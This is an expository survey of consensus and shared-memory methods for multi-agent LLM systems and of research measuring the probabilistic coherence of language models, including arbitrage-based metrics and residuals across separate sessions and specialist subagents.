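In classical consensus algorithms, a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted, but reasoning agents can change their minds. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematical question with 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority now has the correct answer, 13. An orchestrator that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

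The Aegean protocol accepts an answer only when at least α agents give it in β consecutive rounds. With both set to 2, the first majority for 17 isn't enough, and 13 wins if it keeps its majority for one more round. Once enough agents agree, Aegean cancels the ones still working. This can save a lot of time because models differ widely in speed. On a hard mathematics test, the fastest of three models averaged 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest averaged 370.6. Aegean reduced the average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5% of the methods it replaced.

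Ruan and colleagues also replace the usual validity requirement with a quality requirement, because a valid answer could still come from the weakest agent. They prove that Aegean's answer is at least as good as the best of the initial answers from some majority of the agents. But the proof assumes that an agent who reads several answers with their reasoning never does worse than the best of them, and their own data contradict this. On the hard mathematics test, Llama 3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54% after reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1's own answers had been right 70% of the time.

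Stability is also weaker evidence than it looks. In an example from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, two rational agents say 1/4 four times between them before moving to 3/4. They would meet Aegean's test while still at 1/4. A larger β makes such mistakes less likely, but each extra round requires more model calls.

### Copies that converge

Agents can also coordinate by reading and writing shared notes. If several machines each keep a copy of the notes, a designer must choose what happens when two agents write at once. Under strong consistency, the copies behave like a single copy, so a reader always sees the latest completed write. Under eventual consistency, each copy accepts writes immediately and passes them on later, and the copies become identical once the writing stops and every write has reached every copy. Whittaker and Hellerstein note in *Interactive Checks for Coordination Avoidance*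 that strongly consistent systems are easier to reason about but slower and less available.

Some data types make the copies converge automatically. *CodeCRDT* (2025) credits the theory of these conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) to Shapiro and colleagues in 2011. In the simplest kind, merges give the same result in any order or grouping, and merging the same data twice has no further effect. One example is a set of notes that agents only add to, where copies are merged by taking their union. Two copies that have received the same notes must be identical, even if the notes arrived in different orders or more than once.

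Copies of a database can become identical and still break a rule the data must follow. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, consider a payroll database in which no two employees may have the same ID. One copy adds Stan with ID 5, while another adds Mary with ID 5. Each copy obeys the rule on its own, but after they merge, both contain two employees with ID 5.

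Bailis and colleagues found the exact condition for avoiding this, which they call invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule that the data must always satisfy. Copies can accept changes without consulting one another, and still converge without breaking the rule, if and only if merging any two valid states that developed from a common starting point gives another valid state. When this condition holds, each copy only has to check its own changes. Otherwise, some pair of changes is safe separately but not together, and a copy that can't reach the others can't tell whether one of them has already made the conflicting change.

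The answer depends on the changes as well as the rule:

| Rule | Changes on separate copies | Does the rule survive merging? |
|---|---|---|
| No two employees share an ID | Users choose the IDs | No |
| No two employees share an ID | Each copy assigns IDs from its own range | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Adding employees | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Deleting departments | No |
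| The balance stays above zero | Deposits | Yes |
| The balance stays above zero | Withdrawals | No |

On a standard benchmark for business databases, ten of the twelve rules still held after merging. The analysis, like the constraint lists used in projection, protects only rules that somebody has written down.

### Merging subagents' probabilities

Coherence is also an invariant, and merging often breaks it. Suppose shared notes give three finalists, exactly one of whom will win a prize, probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Two subagents each read new evidence and update their own copies of the notes. The merge then keeps the new value of any entry that either subagent changed.

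| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting notes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| First subagent's copy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second subagent's copy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Every copy after merging | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Kotawala's result for questions with separate owners has the same form, since combining coherent answers is guaranteed to be safe only if no constraint links the modules.

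Averaging the two tables would keep the total at 1, but copies that merged in different orders could end up with different numbers. For example, averaging 0.2 with 0.4 and then with 0.8 gives 0.55, while averaging 0.4 with 0.8 and then with 0.2 gives 0.4. A designer can avoid both problems by storing each subagent's latest full table as a separate entry and averaging them only when somebody reads the notes. All copies with the same entries then give the same coherent answer, although the average may leave out much of what the subagents know.

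### Shared memory in current agent systems

Agent developers only recently began applying these ideas. *S-Bus* (2026) cites an analysis of 200 production runs in which consistency errors accounted for 23 to 31% of the failures in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* stated that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. By June, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reported a first set of formal definitions, with computer-checked proofs.

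CRDTs work well for making copies of shared data identical, which is the part of the problem they were built for. *MELD* (2026) uses one to track the status of each claim in agents' memories. After a network split ended, the copies became identical again in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 under a last-write-wins rule. *AgentRoom* (2026) merges coding agents' edits to shared files character by character. Identical copies may still not contain a working program. AgentRoom also lets an agent claim a file for itself and checks that the brackets balance.

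Merging helps less when notes contradict each other. In an example from *LatticeMind* (2026), one agent reads the current policy and writes that approvals follow a new path, while another relies on an outdated note and writes that the old path is still active. If merging kept every note, the copies would converge, but each would contain both claims. Under a last-write-wins rule, the copies would also converge, but on the outdated claim if the agent with the outdated note wrote last.

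Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, instead resolve conflicts with a program that scores each claim. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1, for how recent the claim is, how good its evidence is, and how reliable its author has been on that subject. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the program keeps both claims, and the existing one stays active. Suppose a day-old claim backed by a database record gets 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and a new claim backed only by the agent's word gets 1, 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are 0.63 and 0.60, so the new claim doesn't replace the old one.

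They compared this with letting the last write win, using questions answered from web sources and a synthetic test of agent memory. A wrong overwrite occurs when the right claim was available but the program selected another.

| | Last write wins | Evidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Web questions: conflicts decided | 89.5% | 20.6% |
| Web questions: wrong overwrites among those decided | 12.2% | 3.9% |
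| Web questions: correct decisions among all conflicts | 34.3% | 8.7% |
| Synthetic test: conflicts decided | 96.6% | 57.7% |
| Synthetic test: wrong overwrites among those decided | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| Synthetic test: correct decisions among all conflicts | 56.8% | 39.9% |

The scores prevented many wrong overwrites, mostly by leaving conflicts undecided. This helps if a person or another agent can look into the undecided cases, but it helps little if the system has to act immediately.

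### Sameness, truth and coherence

Jlassi and colleagues point out that convergence does not indicate whether the result is correct. A consensus algorithm works equally well whether the proposals are true or false, because validity requires only that some agent proposed the result. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of some small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) confidently agree on false claims, and that the pattern of connections between the agents has little effect on the outcome.

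Agents can also reach consensus on each question separately and end up with incoherent beliefs. Suppose there are four finalists for one prize, and four honest agents each give a different finalist 0.7 and the other three 0.1, so each agent's probabilities sum to 1. They apply the filter to each finalist in turn, with *B* = 1 in case one agent is faulty. For each finalist, the filter discards the 0.7 and one of the 0.1s, so after one round all four agents give every finalist 0.1. This result meets all three requirements, because the agents agree, they have finished, and three of them proposed 0.1 for each finalist at the start, but each agent's probabilities now sum to 0.4.

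The agents could avoid this by treating each full table as one proposal and reaching exact consensus on one of them. Validity would then guarantee that the chosen table was coherent, as long as every working agent's table was coherent. But every agent would have to answer every question, as averaging also requires.

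## How incoherent are current models when each question is asked in a separate session?

Even a single agent's table is often incoherent when the model answers each question in a separate session, without access to the others. Researchers have measured this since 2023, and tests from September and October 2026 cover models from most of the leading developers.

### The first checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to find errors in forecasts whose outcomes nobody would know for years. If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can yet tell which. They put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and made four checks:

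- An event and its negation should have probabilities that sum to one.
- Two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.
- Some forecasts can move in only one direction over time. The men's 100-metre world record, for example, can't get slower.
- The probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

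| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Repeating the rewording test with four identical copies of each question showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. When GPT-4 was told to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its rewording violations rose to 17.3%.

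Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, introduced a way to tell bias from noise, which they took from research on human judgment. They combined separate answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

Errors that are as likely to be too high as too low cancel out on average, so an average far from zero indicates a bias. In tests of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, the averages were furthest from zero for expressions that add more terms than they subtract, which is the same pattern people show.

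A bias towards 0.5 would explain this. Suppose a model answers 0.8θ + 0.1 when it should answer θ. If A has probability 0.3, "B but not A" 0.2 and "A or B" 0.5, the model answers 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the expression comes to 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of 0. In general, it comes to 0.10 for each added term in excess of the subtracted ones. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

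*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten checks and measured violations of each by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The trader bets with an automated market maker whose payments depend on the logarithms of the probabilities, so errors near 0 and 1 yield more profit. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) are both off by 0.1. The guaranteed profit is 0.010 on the first pair but 0.057 on the second, where one answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the other gives 1%.

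A check counted as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of rewording checks. Larger violations were associated with less accurate forecasts, but the strength of the association varied widely between checks. Across forecasters, the profit on one check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, compared with 0.14 for the check on "or" questions. Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

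### Arbitrage profit

Andrews and Sarkar use a single measure that covers every logical relation among a fixed list of events. An arbitrageur, someone who bets only for a certain gain, can bet on or against each event at the model's stated probability, with stakes that total at most $1. The arbitrage profit is the largest gain the arbitrageur can guarantee:

max over stakes *b* with Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over worlds *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ].

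Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in world *j* and 0 otherwise. A negative stake is a bet against the event. This is a linear program, and by de Finetti's theorem its value is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one example, a model gave a 0.4000 chance that a stock would have a small loss the next day, a 0.3833 chance that it would have a small gain, and a 0.8167 chance that it would have one or the other. The first two numbers sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. At prices set by these probabilities, an arbitrageur can buy a bet on a small loss and a bet on a small gain, each paying a third of a dollar if it wins, and sell a bet with the same payout on either one happening. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, because the bet sold wins exactly when one of the bets bought does. The arbitrageur keeps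 a certain profit of 0.0334/3, or about $0.0111.

The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. It is the smallest limit on the change to any one probability that still allows them all to be made coherent. In the example, raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 closes the gap, and the gap can't be closed if every change is smaller than 0.0111.

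A two-player game shows why profit equals distance. An opponent picks a coherent distribution, and the arbitrageur then places the bet with the highest average profit under it. The best bet puts the whole dollar on the event where the stated probability is furthest from the opponent's, and earns that difference on average. The opponent therefore picks the distribution whose largest difference from the stated probabilities is smallest, and that difference is the distance. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about games of this kind, the arbitrageur can guarantee the same average profit when moving first, and this guaranteed amount is the arbitrage profit.

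Adding questions to the list can't lower the profit, because the arbitrageur can ignore them and place the same bets as before. If the new questions have no logical link to the old ones, the profit is the larger of the two groups' profits. If they are related, they may make new bets possible. A low profit may therefore mean only that the researchers asked few questions, and profits from different lists are hard to compare.

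### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied this measure to forecasts of next-day stock returns. They chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date from the second half of 2025, and showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: large loss, small loss, small gain and large gain. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and they asked about each event in a separate session.

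The most coherent of the 15 models was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, with an average profit of 0.0021 per dollar staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. On an average stock-day, making Mistral's answers coherent would require moving at least one probability by about 20 percentage points.

Accuracy varied far less than coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. One likely reason is that next-day returns are very hard to predict, so even a good forecaster can't do much better. Ranking the models by coherence still gave a similar order to ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

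Even GPT-OSS-120B was measurably incoherent. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could explain no more than 0.00005. The average profit rose to between 0.007 and 0.008 when the question was about a single day's return two, five or ten years later.

### Joint events, stray remarks and averaging

The follow-up experiments all used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models. In one, the model was given the returns of two stocks and also answered 16 questions about joint events, such as a small gain for one stock together with a large loss for the other. Adding these questions raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's original score.

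A longer list can by itself raise the arbitrageur's profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. Every list had four single events and four joint ones. In the "linked" lists, some of the joint events (all four in the two-stock lists, two of the four in the two-day lists) together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to sum to that event's probability. The "dispersed" lists contained no such set. The profit was higher on the linked lists, by 0.0010 for events on two stocks and by 0.0021 for events on two days. The extra equation gives the arbitrageur another way to profit from inconsistent answers.

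Another experiment tested the effect of adding a remark from the user to each question. In different versions, the user mentioned having drunk coffee that morning, having a phone battery at 70%, or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the seven remarks raised incoherence, and the gut feeling and a remark about feeling optimistic raised it most. All 14 questions carried the same remark, so a mention of 70% could have raised the probabilities given for both an event and its complement. Incoherence rose up to about tenfold, but from a very low base, and a profit of 0.02 would still be only a tenth of Mistral's.

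Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Incoherence rose when the prompt included a news headline about the company, or instructions to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions. It fell when the prompt supplied the counts instead.

Averaging several answers to each question can't raise incoherence above the average for single runs, because the distance to a convex set is a convex function. But the improvement was small, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions.

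### Asking everything at once

When a single prompt listed all 14 events, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but asking about two more loosely connected events together increased it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events, including political and economic ones. They built 30 groups of related questions to test three rules: two descriptions of one event should get the same probability, exhaustive alternatives should sum to one, and a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one. Across separate chats, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a group were in one dialogue, the share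 fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Filbry and colleagues infer that models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists between chats. But coherence within a dialogue may require little reasoning. A model that has given a 0.6 probability that a merger closes can subtract to get 0.4 for the merger not closing, without considering the merger again. The second number is then consistent with the first but isn't evidence that the first was right.

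Grouping questions in one request doesn't make every system more consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each question instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When they asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Sending all ten questions about an item in one request left that figure unchanged. Jev's developer hasn't published its architecture, but the result would make sense if Jev handled each question in a request independently.

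### Hidden causes and the log-odds residual

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a relation that models can't check by simple subtraction. The law of total probability states that the probability of an event X is the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden cause *z*, weighted by how likely each cause is:

P(X) = Σ over *z* of P(*z*) · P(X given *z*).

In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile factory will shut. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives each source's track record but does not state which kind it is. From these records, one newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The factory has a 0.114 chance of shutting if that newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

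0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared the direct answer for X with the value that the other answers implied, called the decomposition. The log-odds residual is

*r* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*d*/(1 − *d*)],

where *p* is the direct answer and *d* is the decomposition. If a model gave the factory a 0.35 chance of shutting and got everything else right, *r* would be about 0.20. The scale magnifies differences near 0 and 1, so that going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from a third to a half. For answers close to 50%, each 0.1 of residual corresponds to roughly 2.5 percentage points. Answers outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99 count as 0.01 or 0.99, because log-odds grow without limit near 0 and 1.

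A residual can come from unstable answers or from judgments that really conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that ..." and "How likely is it that ...". Suppose one model's residuals look like the first column below on every item, and another model's look like the second.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.3 | −0.6 |
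| Second wording | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Third wording | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average with sign | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The average size of the residual is the same for both models. But the second model's residuals cancel across wordings, while the first model's stay near 0.4 however one asks. Potash turns this into two estimates:

noise² = average over items of the variance across the three wordings,

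persistent² = average over items of (mean residual)² − noise²/3.

The subtraction removes the third of the noise variance that remains in the mean of three noisy numbers. If the result is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero. The first model has noise of 0.1 and a persistent residual of about 0.40, while the second has noise of 0.6 and a persistent residual of zero.

### Seven models compared

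The table shows the main results. Its last column shows the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model used for reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 16,900 |
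| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 1,100 |

An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The persistent residual and the noise can exceed the mean residual because they come from a smaller, harder set of questions and because squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

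The two best models' direct answers differed from their decompositions by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same mean residual, but averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's, which came mostly from noise, and leave most of Gemini's. DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few. About 44% of the variance in its residuals persisted across wordings, the highest share of any model, compared with roughly a quarter for Gemini and Haiku and 4% for GLM. The intervals are wide because there were only 83 repeated comparisons. Opus's estimate is 0, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.14, so it may be no better than GPT, whose estimate is 0.08.

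Most of the persistent incoherence varied from one item to the next, so no fixed correction would remove it. The small overall biases also differed in direction, with Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tending to be higher than their decompositions and Gemini's tending to be lower. Zhu and Griffiths, by contrast, found a bias that older models shared.

The residuals depended heavily on the kind of question:

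| Question | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a fault, all numbers given | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Diagnosing a fault, evidence in words | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Several claims that must all be true, all numbers given | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Several claims that must all be true, evidence in words | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Models did worst when they had to both turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims. Converting the words was evidently not the main difficulty, since models did it well when diagnosing faults.

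A few failures had an identifiable cause. One item listed 300 batteries from two production lines and asked what fraction would keep their capacity if a technician slow-charged all of them. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the success rate among the batteries that had been slow-charged. Most of those came from the better production line, so their success rate was too high to apply to all 300. DeepSeek's own answers about each line implied the correct figure, 0.605.

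Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a model. Wordings that produced more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 and every interval including zero. Some reasoning may still be better than none. When Filbry and colleagues had models update probabilities on a series of experimental results within one context, switching reasoning on brought the answers much closer to the correct ones.

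### How much of the link with error is arithmetic?

In every model Potash tested, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The direct answer's average error was two to five times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. The residual is therefore useful as a warning, because it can be computed without knowing the right answer.

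Part of the correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error is unavoidable. If the direct answer and the decomposition differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more. If their errors were independent and normally distributed with the same typical size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. This benchmark is rough because the real errors are probably not independent, but it suggests that much of the observed correlation needs no further explanation. The rest may arise because both estimates are worse on hard questions.

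A large residual also doesn't show which estimate to distrust. Among each model's most incoherent answers, the direct answer was usually further from the truth for Gemini, while the decomposition was usually further off for Haiku and DeepSeek. Over all questions, the decomposition was the better estimate only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so routinely replacing direct answers with it would not help much.

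The correlation between coherence and accuracy across models in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment is also partly arithmetical. Projecting a model's probabilities onto the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error by at least the squared distance they move. At least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was off by about 0.2, so projection would lower its Brier score by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, whatever the stocks did. The reduction could be much larger if many of the 14 were off. The best and worst models' Brier scores differed by only 0.019. Some models also had training data from after the test dates. A model that remembered the actual returns would be both more accurate and more coherent, which would strengthen the correlation.

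Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, even when they appeared well calibrated. Common methods for reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged.

### Are the stated probabilities beliefs?

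A model can give different probabilities depending on how a researcher measures them. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in two ways. In one, they measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "yes" rather than "no". In the other, they asked it to write a probability. They compared its answers to "the label is X" and "the label is not X" across 480 such pairs.

| | Chance of replying "yes" | Written probability |
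|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from one | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "no" more likely for both statements | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" more likely for both statements | 4 | 47 |

The weights and the questions were the same, but one method gave totals that were too low and the other gave totals that were too high. If the model has a single underlying belief about each label, at least one of these methods measures it inaccurately. An incoherence score therefore depends on how the model is questioned as well as on the model itself.

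The form of the question also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills found GPT-5's numerical ratings coherent under one fixed prompt format. When the benchmark varied the format, models' yes-or-no judgments changed with the wording.

A model may sometimes understand a question differently from the researcher. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, had Jev sort customer requests into 150 specific types, either directly or through ten broad categories. One customer wanted help paying an electricity bill. Asked directly, Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1. Asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" zero. The dataset files bill payments under "banking", so multiplying the probability of the category by that of the type within it gave "pay bill" zero. Jev's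 answers are incoherent under the dataset's categories, but they make sense if "utility" means the electricity company.

Across 1,000 such requests, going through the categories lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1%. It raised the accuracy of Laya, a small open model, from 23.1% to 44.4%. Joy warns that claims about a model's internal beliefs would need further evidence, because each version of the question changes both the instructions and the list of choices.

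Results from one domain may not carry over to another. Andrews and Sarkar caution that their evidence concerns stock returns, and that their ranking of models might change if the questions were asked differently. Potash found that Gemini's mean residual was more than eight times as large on linked claims as on fault diagnosis, though both tests presented the evidence in words. A designer who wants to know how coherent a system will be needs to test it on the kinds of question it will receive, in the sessions and formats it will use.

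## What goes wrong when subagents each answer part of a question?

In May 2026, Kotawala reported asking four specialist language models which sector would produce the largest stock-market debut by an American AI startup that year. Each model judged one of four sectors as a yes-or-no question, without seeing the other three. Exactly one sector could win, but the four probabilities added up to 2.5, and three of the models gave their own sector a probability above 0.5.

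### The compositional residual

Kotawala measures such failures with the compositional residual. One first makes each module's answers coherent by themselves, then assembles the system's answer and measures its straight-line distance to the coherent set:

ε* = ‖*p* − *q*‖,

where *p* is the assembled answer and *q* is the coherent point nearest to it. If exactly one of *m* outcomes must happen, the nearest point usually comes from subtracting the same amount from every number, so

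ε* = |total − 1| / √*m*.

For the startup question the excess is 1.5, and each specialist loses 0.375.

| Specialist | Stated probability | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.73 | 0.355 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.71 | 0.335 |
| Total | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The residual is 1.5/√4, or 0.75. Kotawala shows that with tickets that pay $1, a bookmaker's guaranteed profit is at most √*m* times the residual. The startup question reaches that limit of $1.50, because a user who bought all four tickets would pay $2.50 for a certain $1.

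This was the worst of 100 similar questions, each with several mutually exclusive outcomes. All had a positive residual, and in nearly nine out of ten the total was above one. Totals were especially high, around 2, for questions about which company's model would top an AI benchmark at the end of the year. Residuals were smallest for questions that had only two realistic outcomes, or whose odds the models had probably learned in training.

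Answers like the four startup numbers can't be well calibrated in general, although Kotawala describes each as well calibrated for the question its specialist received. Exactly one of the four sectors wins, so if specialists' probabilities averaged 0.62 over many groups like this one, they would be overconfident as well as incoherent, because the events they judged would happen only 25% of the time.

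### Four models with random assignments

The main experiment isolates the incoherence that comes from mixing models. Kotawala took 469 groups of related questions, mostly from the set Paleka and colleagues built for their consistency checks and the rest from Polymarket, a prediction market. The same four models each answered every question eight times. A program averaged each model's answers and adjusted the averages so that each model was coherent within every group. It then assembled the system's answer to each group by picking a model at random for each question. Doing this four times per group gave 1,876 assembled answers.

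For comparison, Kotawala also filled the four roles with four runs of a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The average residuals below come from subsets of the groups.

| Relation | Incoherent answers, four models | Average residual, four models | Average residual, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome happens (a partition) | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| An event and its opposite | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
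| A, B, and "A or B" | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |

Since every model was coherent before the mixing, the incoherence in the first two columns must come from disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives a merger a 0.7 chance of closing and a 0.3 chance of not closing, while another gives 0.5 and 0.5. The two answers add up to 1 if the same model gives both, but to 1.2 or 0.8 if each model gives one, and the residual is then about 0.14 in either case. Random assignment splits the questions between the models half the time, so the average squared residual is 0.01.

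For any pair of opposites, that average equals half the sum of the variances of the models' answers to the two questions. A designer can therefore predict the residual from how much the models disagree, before assigning questions to models. Kotawala's formulas for partitions, opposites and "or" relations came within 7% of the observed values. The observed value for "and" relations was 17% below the prediction.

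The merger example also helps explain why the relations differ. With four models, the same model answers both questions in a pair of opposites a quarter of the time, and its two answers can't be incoherent. Partitions usually contain more questions, so one model rarely answers them all. "And" and "or" relations permit a range of values, so models can disagree somewhat and still give coherent answers.

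Four runs of one model still produced between 22% and 60% of the residual that four different models did. In a test with three of the models, Kotawala raised the number of answers sampled per question from 8 to 32, and the residual barely changed.

Kotawala also made Haiku always choose its most probable words, and the residual on opposites rose from 0.025 to 0.096. This rise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because nearly identical runs that are each coherent on the whole group would barely disagree. The figure makes more sense if it measures how incoherent one model's separate answers are with each other before any repair.

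Kotawala repeated the partition test with the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning off), DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of the assembled answers were still incoherent. That percentage includes tiny residuals, and only about a quarter exceeded 0.1. Newer models may be more coherent individually, as the best ones in Potash's tests were. But the program had already made every model coherent, so closing the gap would also require the models to agree with one another.

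### Comparing the remedies

Kotawala tried several ways of removing the incoherence from partitions. The table shows the average residual before and after each method, and the number of specialist calls compared with asking once about each outcome. The starting values differ because the tests used different sets of questions or models.

| Remedy | Before | After | Specialist calls |
|---|---|---|---|
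| A web search for each specialist | 0.260 | 0.283 | 1× |
| A list of the alternatives in each prompt | 0.235 | 0.090 | 1× |
| The list, plus the rule that the probabilities sum to one | 0.235 | 0.081 | 1× |
| Another model combines the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | 1×, plus one call to combine |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 plans and can ask again | 0.235 | 0.009 | 4.7× |
| GPT-5.5 plans and can ask again | 0.235 | 0 | 7.0× |
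| Projection | 0.214 | 0 | 1× |

When the specialists searched the web, the residual stayed the same or rose in 20 of 30 groups. In the worst case, three specialists each estimated the probability of a different range for the world's population in mid-2027. Each found recent United Nations estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion but still didn't know about the other ranges, and gave its own a probability of about 0.7. The three probabilities' total rose from 1.25 to 2.22.

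Listing the alternatives helped much more. Adding the rule about the total made no significant difference (*p* = 0.18). The list and the rule together cut the residual on the startup question from 0.74 to 0.12. But they increased the residual in 18 of the 100 groups, mostly on political and economic questions where the separate answers already summed to nearly one. For the party of California's next governor, it rose from 0.10 to 0.26.

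In another test, Kotawala showed specialists the alternatives, the rule and the other specialists' earlier numbers. The average residual over 20 groups fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no group became fully coherent and three got worse. One possible reason is that the specialists all correct at once. If each of the two merger subagents is shown the other's 0.6 and lowers its own to 0.4, the total goes from 1.2 to 0.8.

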